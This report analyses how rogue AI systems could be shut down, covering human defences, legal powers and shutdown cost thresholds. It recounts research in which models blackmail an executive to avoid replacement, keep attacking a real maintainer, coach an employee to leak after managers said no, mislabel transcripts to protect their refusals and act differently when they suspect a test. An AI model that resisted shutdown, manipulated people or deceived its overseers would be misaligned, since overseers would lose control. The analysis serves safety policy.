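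Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated responses to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. They edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. A system's answer about whether manipulating someone would be wrong is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

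Six of the seven models that the researchers compared this way often attacked despite saying that it would cause harm. The researchers suspect that the exception, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better partly because it more often thought that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, and gives improved training as the other explanation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds that the findings come only from cybersecurity tests, so the same failures may not appear in other work.

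A similar case happened outside any test. The maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a change that an autonomous agent had submitted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Blackmail in simulations

Claude 4's simulated blackmail of a supervisor was part of a larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of managing email at an invented company. Each model read that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail. In one version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a global outlook. In another, the model had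 no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same aims. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate with replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
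| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% |

No model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to decide first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it thought it was being tested.

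These rates are a poor guide to how models would behave in ordinary offices. The researchers had designed the scenario to remove alternatives to blackmail, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. They also admit that placing the affair so close to the shutdown plan may have prompted the models to use it. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, as saying that it took hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. But the researchers had not tuned the scenario to other developers' models, and most of those also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

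The study measured whether models would send a threat but didn't test whether an executive would give in to one. A real executive in Kyle's position could forward the message to the security team, and the threat would be a strong reason to shut the system down sooner. Blackmail works best on someone who would lose more from the secret getting out than from leaving the system on, and who believes that nobody else will find out about the threat.

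Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test, but some of the improvement may come from recognising a famous scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues also found a gentler form of influence, which might be harder to resist. They placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The model raised the problem internally, and managers told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. A nervous junior researcher, played by another AI model, could still post where outsiders would see it. She did so after Claude gave her the evidence, told her who was relying on the false result, helped her word the post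 and assured her several times that she did not have to act.

Claude's cause was good, and each of its messages looked reasonable by itself. The researchers had no reliable way to detect this kind of coaching automatically, so they could not say how common it was. A system that could not stop a shutdown itself might similarly coach an employee who already doubted the order.

### The protests over GPT-4o

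People may resist a shutdown even when the AI system has done nothing to prevent it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the old model, while others said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did.

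In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, with petitions and the slogan "#keep4o", but this time OpenAI went ahead. The users' first campaign had kept the model available for about six more months.

People defended GPT-4o even though it had no plan to make them do so. OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and in April 2025 had to withdraw an update that made it flatter people too much. Ordinary commercial training can therefore make people attached to a model, and an AI system that was trying to avoid shutdown could benefit from that attachment without having to create it.

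The case is weak evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI could have switched off the model at any time and nobody was claiming it was about to cause a disaster. Users might accept the loss of a companion if they believed it was dangerous. But a small group of devoted customers changed an executive's mind in about a day, and a one-day delay could matter a great deal if copies of a system were spreading.

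### Protecting the people at the switch

The usual defence against a corrupted employee is the two-person rule, under which nobody can take a dangerous action alone. Armed forces have long applied it to nuclear weapons, with no known unauthorised launch. For an AI off switch, the effect depends on what the two people have to agree about. Suppose an AI system has a chance p of winning over any one person, independently of the others. If both people must agree to a shutdown, the system can block it by winning over either of them, so

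chance of blocking = 1 − (1 − p)².

If either can order the shutdown alone, the system has to win over both, and

chance of blocking = p².

With p = 0.2, these chances are 36% and 4%. One person should therefore be able to stop the machines, but restarting them should require two people. This rule makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, and an attacker could persuade one technician to turn off something that people need. The rule suits a single site better than a regional power grid.

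A two-person rule adds little protection if both people see the same false information. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve large transfers. The hackers had tampered with the web page where staff reviewed the transaction, so each of them approved what looked like a routine payment. An AI system that fed falsified logs to everyone in a control room could defeat the rule in the same way. At least one of the two people should have evidence from a source that the system cannot alter, or from someone outside the organisation.

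Separation of duties gives different parts of a task to different people. The engineers who work with a model every day know it best, but they are also the most likely to trust it, like it or depend on its success. Someone who never converses with the model could hold the switch instead. This would prevent direct persuasion and most attachment, but the switch holder would still need someone to tell them about the danger. If the engineers do that, the model can influence the switch holder through them.

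Another AI model could screen the messages that reach the switch holder, but it might side with the system the switch controls. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that an honest label would help train such refusals away, compared with 3% when told that an honest label would protect them. Stricter definitions removed most of the errors, but a screening model still needs its own checks.

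Rehearsed procedures protect against impersonation. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. A call to a known number could have exposed the fraud. Shutdown staff could check any order to cancel a shutdown or restart the machines in the same way, and keep the machines off until they have confirmed it. If managers have also agreed in advance which signs require a shutdown, a technician doesn't have to debate the decision with a persuasive AI.

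Threats need a different remedy. An organisation can promise not to punish staff who report being blackmailed, whatever the secret is. It can also keep the names of switch holders out of files that the system can read, which would make those people harder to bribe or threaten.

Patient human attackers have breached companies that had strong reasons to take such precautions. In March 2022, hackers stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that they got in by sending a fake job offer to an engineer at Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. Withdrawals required five of nine keys, but Sky Mavis held four and still had access to a fifth, so breaking into one company was enough. The theft shows that deceiving one employee can be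 enough to defeat a rule that requires several approvals. People planned it, so it does not show that an AI system could do the same alone, but an AI system could approach many more people at once.

These defences work best for technicians, whose job can be as simple as obeying a verified order to open a breaker. Executives, officials and judges have to weigh arguments before they decide, so they can't refuse to hear them. Many of them also use AI models to summarise evidence and draft documents. They could at least take advice on a shutdown from people who have not relied on the system in question, and read the evidence itself instead of a summary.

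## Legal power to order a shutdown

A technician can check that an order to open a breaker came from a government official, but the official also needs the legal power to give it. Companies can stop their own systems without permission, so this power matters when a developer or data centre operator refuses. Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully.

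### Existing American powers

Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown on an unwilling company is to go to court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. In February 2010, Microsoft used one to cut off 277 internet domain names that criminals used to control the Waledac botnet.

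Microsoft spent months investigating before it went to court. A judge may act within a day, but only after someone has gathered the evidence, found a legal claim and worked out whom the order should name. In the hypothetical case of the agent on leased machines, the hospitals would have to do all this before a judge could act.

Electricity law does not clearly give the government the power to shut down a data centre. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, but Congress intended that power to maintain the electricity supply. A newer section lets the secretary order measures to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. The secretary might be able to use it against an AI system that was attacking the grid, but probably not against one that was extorting money from hospitals.

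The Communications Act of 1934 allows the US president to close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No president has used this power to shut down the internet, and a rogue AI may not count as a threat of war.

These gaps matter most for a moderately dangerous system. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. An agent that had broken into a few hundred organisations would be a serious crime problem, but the companies involved would still expect the government to follow ordinary procedure.

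Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A law that lets a minister order a shutdown doesn't establish which building the system is in or who will turn off the backup generators. Such an order is much easier to carry out when the developer controls every copy and is willing to obey, as in June 2026.

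### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the US government learned of their report. The rest happened quickly (times are US Eastern):

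- **12 June, 1 pm:** Officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to an Axios source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026).
- **12 June, 5:21 pm:** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were.
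- **Late on 12 June:** Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 around the world.

The ban applied only to foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, so it happened no more than about seven hours after the letter arrived.

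This is good evidence that a developer can stop a model within hours, even one deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also suggests that a binding order can work where a request fails. Former White House chief AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic did obey the letter, though it publicly disagreed with it.

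The case provides little evidence about stopping a rogue AI. Neither model resisted, and nobody suspected them of acting on their own. The government was worried about people misusing them. Nobody shut down a data centre or cut off any chips, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. The company also knew where its models were running and fully controlled the software that served them.

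The two sides still disagreed about whether the danger was real. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described what the company had seen as a few minor, already known software flaws. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

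Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Several less capable models could, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

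If those tests are right, the government removed a widely used model over an ability that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, but government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. This may make a future shutdown less likely, because officials could raise concerns before hundreds of millions of people were using a model.

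### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law lets the department tell a single company, privately and without warning, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used these notices, called "is informed" letters, fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order against Anthropic unprecedented.

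Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on the letter's text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and is more sceptical. The Commerce Department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But its order applied to citizens of every foreign country, and the letter named no military-intelligence use.

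The underlying legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Someone who receives a copy of the weights has clearly received the technology, but someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

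The government could reply that foreigners can extract some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts that version. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

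A customer sued the government on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The order's legal basis was uncertain, but it worked for more than two weeks because Anthropic chose to comply before disputing it. Another company might ask a court to block such an order before obeying it. Such a challenge would be a reasonable protection against abuse, but in an emergency it could delay a shutdown until it was too late to work.

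Export law would also be a poor tool against a rogue AI, even if every court upheld its use. It controls who may receive a technology, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could obey an export order and keep serving Americans. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could keep running in a Virginia data centre even if it had no foreign customers.

Both Rozenshtein and Anthropic want Congress to write a proper law. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process based on technical facts.

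### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main attempt to create a legal power to order a shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use that ability.

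The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The secretary could give an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that one of these things had happened outside testing:

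- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for instance by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

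Only the second of these requires serious harm. If a model had been caught deceiving its monitors, the secretary could act before anyone died, which matters because the system may be hard to stop later. The response would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first order the company to slow the model down or disable one of its abilities.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no switch of its own. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had done so. Officials could then check, by inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets these time limits:

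| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company carries out an order | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Secretary answers | Five days; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

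The reporting deadline is the weak point. In the hypothetical example, an AI system needed three days to establish itself elsewhere, so a company could meet the deadline and still report twelve days too late. Companies could report sooner, and officials might learn of an incident from its victims, but the bill doesn't require faster warning.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A year of fines at the maximum rate would total $7.3 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. A large developer could therefore afford to delay complying while it challenged the order. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time too.

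The exception for testing may be a larger gap. All the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light in the summer of 2026 began in tests. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face, but the exception might have left the secretary with no power to act in that case. The government could argue that the activity is no longer a test once the model reaches real companies. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming, a search for a model's weaknesses, as testing in a controlled environment. But it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining the term.

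The limits on which companies are covered create further gaps. Read literally, the revenue rule could exclude a new model such as Fable 5, which was three days old on 12 June and had earned nothing in the previous year. It would also exclude the mid-sized firm that leased machines for its hacking agent, unless the agent earned $500 million. The model's developer might be covered but could not stop the agent, and the data centre operator, which could stop it, does not run an AI system. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could use those updates to close some of these gaps.

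The criticism by Colgan and colleagues therefore applies only partly to this bill. The bill would require developers to have a working software switch, which establishes how to carry out a model-level shutdown, but it has no comparable requirement for buildings or their power supplies.

Other critics doubt that the government should have such a power at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are more likely to misuse the law than to use it to stop an attack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. Reason reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the incident.

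A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it or fake an order. The critic adds that criminals could use open or foreign models instead.

An agent could also switch to another model. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the software around a model to a stage play and the model to an actor with an understudy. If OpenAI cut off an agent, its software could send the same task to Anthropic or a Chinese company. This is a serious problem when a person has given the agent a harmful goal, but it matters less when the danger comes from one model's own aims, because the replacement may not share them.

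### Other bills and California

Members of Congress from both parties have introduced kill-switch bills, according to the Arizona Daily Star, but some Senate Republicans oppose them. The idea has some support in the industry. In September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said society might eventually want rules about mandatory kill switches.

The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as stalled in September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. In October, Frazier and Klaassen's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) still called it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when.

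California came closer to a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any model whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have covered models still in training as well as finished ones, but only copies the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who used enough compute to train such a model.

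SB 1047 would have gone further than the federal bill by giving a second company the means to stop a dangerous training run. However, state officials would have had to go to court to force a company to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

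Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That is fast enough to help in some emergencies, but the law does not let the state order a shutdown.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that set up a panel of experts to write an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, an idea he had previously rejected. The panel will study how such a switch could work, but the order does not require companies to build one.

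### Britain's last-resort powers

A British proposal would have covered the buildings that the American bill leaves out. In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government bill about protecting essential services from cyberattacks. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one.

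The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems were compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A risk would count as catastrophic if it was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI system was acting by itself or a person was directing it.

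In some cases this test is easier to meet early than the American one, because the minister could act on a reasonable belief that disaster was likely. But a computer system would already have to be compromised. The amendment also covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not apply to a model still in training or an agent that one firm used only internally.

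Under the amendment's definition, the minister might have to wait until a developer released a superintelligent AI before acting. That may have surprised some supporters. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti as saying the amendment would help if someone were developing such an AI in Britain. Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI and backed the amendment.

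The amendment dealt directly with how to carry out an order. The regulations would have had to require data centre operators to:

- install the equipment they needed to obey a shutdown order;
- have a secure way to receive orders from the minister;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

These duties would have addressed problems such as the missing cut-off mechanism in Strasbourg and Facebook's failure to rehearse losing its whole network. A secure channel would also make it harder for an AI system to send a false order or cancel a real one. But the text left the details to the regulations, so it did not specify how fast an operator had to act or whether the exercises had to include backup power.

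Failing to meet these duties would have been a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this offence, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. They would then have to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The minister would also have to report any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. These checks would not delay a shutdown because they would come after it.

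Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. Its supporters pursued the idea in the House of Lords, where the government rejected it in September 2026 on the grounds that the models would still exist abroad.

Miotti had already made the main counterargument, that Britain was "not truly sovereign on AI" if it could not stop a threat on its own soil. On this view, the power to order a shutdown is worth having for the machines Britain can reach, even if other countries have to deal with the rest.

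The government's argument is strongest when the danger comes from what a model can do for anyone who uses it, because most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States and a British order would not stop an American site from serving the same model. If the danger comes instead from a particular agent running on British machines, copies of its model abroad may be causing no harm, and switching off the British machines would interrupt the attack. The agent might already have copied itself or found other machines to use, which is a reason to switch off the British machines quickly and warn other governments.

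A similar distinction applies in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that before restricting an American model, the government should have to show that the model has an ability not already available in open or foreign models. Otherwise, users may switch to models that no American authority can shut down. This test is sensible for a jailbreak like the one in June, but it would be a bad one for a system that was already attacking hospitals, because the attack would be just as harmful even if equally capable models existed elsewhere.

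### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that disobey up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

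These powers are better suited to examining a model over weeks than to stopping an attack within hours. The Commission's AI Office may begin with a formal dialogue in which the provider can offer to fix the problem. The powers also concern the supply of a model in Europe, so a developer could comply by leaving the European market and still run the model elsewhere. For high-risk uses, the Act separately requires a stop button or something similar, to be used by the person overseeing the system rather than by the government.

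China's authorities have broad powers over both AI services and networks. Under 2023 rules on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can also temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to deal with a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

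After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the Chinese government largely disconnected more than 20 million people in the region from the internet for about ten months. It could presumably cut off the area around a cluster of data centres much faster than American officials could, since it would not have to persuade a judge first. But neither a suspension nor a regional blackout in China would stop people in other countries from running Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded.

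## Disagreement about whether to shut down

A minister or company director with clear authority to order a shutdown still has to judge whether the danger justifies it. That judgement can come too late even if no AI system has manipulated anyone, because competent people can read the same warning and disagree about how likely the danger is, how much a shutdown would help and who should bear the resulting losses.

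### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The rule for drastic measures such as a regional blackout also applies to switching off a single system. A shutdown is worth ordering if the chance that the danger is real, times the share of harm averted, times the loss, exceeds the cost of the shutdown. The lowest chance of danger that justifies one is therefore

threshold = cost of shutdown ÷ (share of harm averted × loss).

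In an invented example, shutting down a widely used model would cost $2 billion in lost business. If the model turned out to be dangerous, it could do $500 billion of damage, and a prompt shutdown would prevent half of that. For society as a whole, the threshold is

$2 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion) = 0.8%.

Society should therefore stop the model even if it is 99% likely to be harmless. Now suppose the firm that runs the model would pay the whole cost of the shutdown but would bear only $10 billion of the loss, because it would go bankrupt before paying for the rest. Its threshold is

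$2 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion) = 40%.

If everyone agrees that the chance of danger is 10%, the government should want the model shut down, while directors who think only of their shareholders should want to keep it running. They can disagree without either side being dishonest or wrong about the facts. Making the firm pay for more of the damage would bring their thresholds for shutting down closer together, but only up to a point, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns.

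In practice, people will also disagree about the chance of danger. No existing test can distinguish a 0.3% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, yet society's threshold lies between them. Barnett and Scher point out that the same evidence about AI risk convinces some people but not others. In June 2026, for example, the American government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was.

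Waiting for more evidence, the natural response to such a disagreement, can also reduce the share of harm that a shutdown would avert. Suppose that on Monday officials see a 3% chance of danger, well above the 0.8% threshold at which a shutdown is worthwhile. They wait until Friday, when they are 30% sure. By then the system has copied itself so widely that a shutdown would avert only 1% of the harm, which raises the threshold to 40%. Shutting down is no longer worthwhile, even though the danger now seems ten times as likely as it did on Monday.

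A cheaper measure can be justified on weaker evidence. If isolating one suspect data centre cost $20 million and averted 5% of the harm, the threshold would be only 0.08%. People who disagree about a full shutdown might still agree to isolate one data centre.

The rule can't resolve disagreements between people who value the loss very differently. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible, and counts it as almost infinitely bad, will get a threshold close to zero and want to stop almost any advanced system, while someone who thinks extinction is too speculative to count will get a much higher threshold. Better monitoring may narrow their disagreement about probabilities, but not about how to value the loss.

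### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how people with relevant experience might handle such a decision. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results in October. They designed each two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who acted as senior officials advising the US president on national security. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

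The story unfolded in two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

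In the first turn, players favoured different responses depending on whom they suspected. Those who blamed China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation, because the two countries would have to lock down networks together before it spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could have made the right response impossible.

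The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attacks, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

Once the players wanted to shut something down, they found that they did not know how. They considered the government's ability to switch off robots, vehicles and industrial equipment poor, and some doubted that a coordinated shutdown was possible at all. They had no list of the infrastructure most in need of unplugging and no estimate of what unplugging it would do to the public. They also wanted:

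- a fast way to analyse an AI system and trace its origin;
- communications that the agents could not have compromised;
- backups for finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI;
- a response plan written before the crisis.

The players still disagreed on some points after they knew that AI agents were responsible. In two sessions they discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

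A role-play like this is a good way to learn what people would ask for and which choices conflict. It can't show how often real officials would fail to agree, since four sessions are too few and nobody's life or career was at stake. RAND also chose the scenario to explore loss of control, and changed it slightly between sessions. The exercise was too easy in one respect, because the players learned in the second turn that AI agents were to blame, whereas real officials might argue about that for weeks.

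### Carrying on during an emergency

Two industrial disasters show how operators can hesitate to shut down a system that seems to be working or that they think they are about to fix.

On 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through connected pipelines. Both kept pumping after the first explosion, Claymore for about an hour, which helped keep oil flowing into the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

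Lord Cullen's 1990 public inquiry report on the Piper Alpha fire criticised the delay in stopping production on neighbouring platforms. Their managers knew there was a serious fire but not how bad it was, because they had lost contact with Piper. Stopping production would have been expensive, and Claymore's manager kept pumping while he consulted his company's office on shore. An earlier stop might not have saved Piper, because large gas pipelines, which nobody could have emptied quickly, fed the later and bigger fires. But the managers could have stopped adding oil to the fire without knowing its cause. An AI company whose model is running on a compromised network could face a similar choice if its own machines seemed healthy and its only evidence of disaster came from elsewhere.

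According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, which lost the firm over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

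Knight's staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too. Earlier that morning, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

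Nobody at Knight Capital wanted the trading software to keep running, and the software did nothing to prevent a shutdown. Staff lost time because they looked for the cause before stopping the trades. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented most of the loss.

### How dependence raises the cost

Shutting down a system causes more disruption as more people come to rely on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with deployed models, contrasts such shutdowns with two withdrawals soon after release. Microsoft removed its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become less willing to withdraw models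 as customers use them for more sensitive work, where an interruption could lead to deaths.

The table shows how rising dependence would affect the invented example if the possible loss stayed at $500 billion and a shutdown still prevented half of it.

| How people use the model | Cost of shutdown | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As a convenience | $2 billion | 0.8% |
| For the daily operations of many businesses | $20 billion | 8% |
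| In hospitals and utilities with no good substitute | $100 billion | 40% |

A shutdown that cost $250 billion would not be worth it even if the danger were certain. Even at much lower costs, justifying a shutdown would require much stronger evidence of danger than people are likely to get in time.

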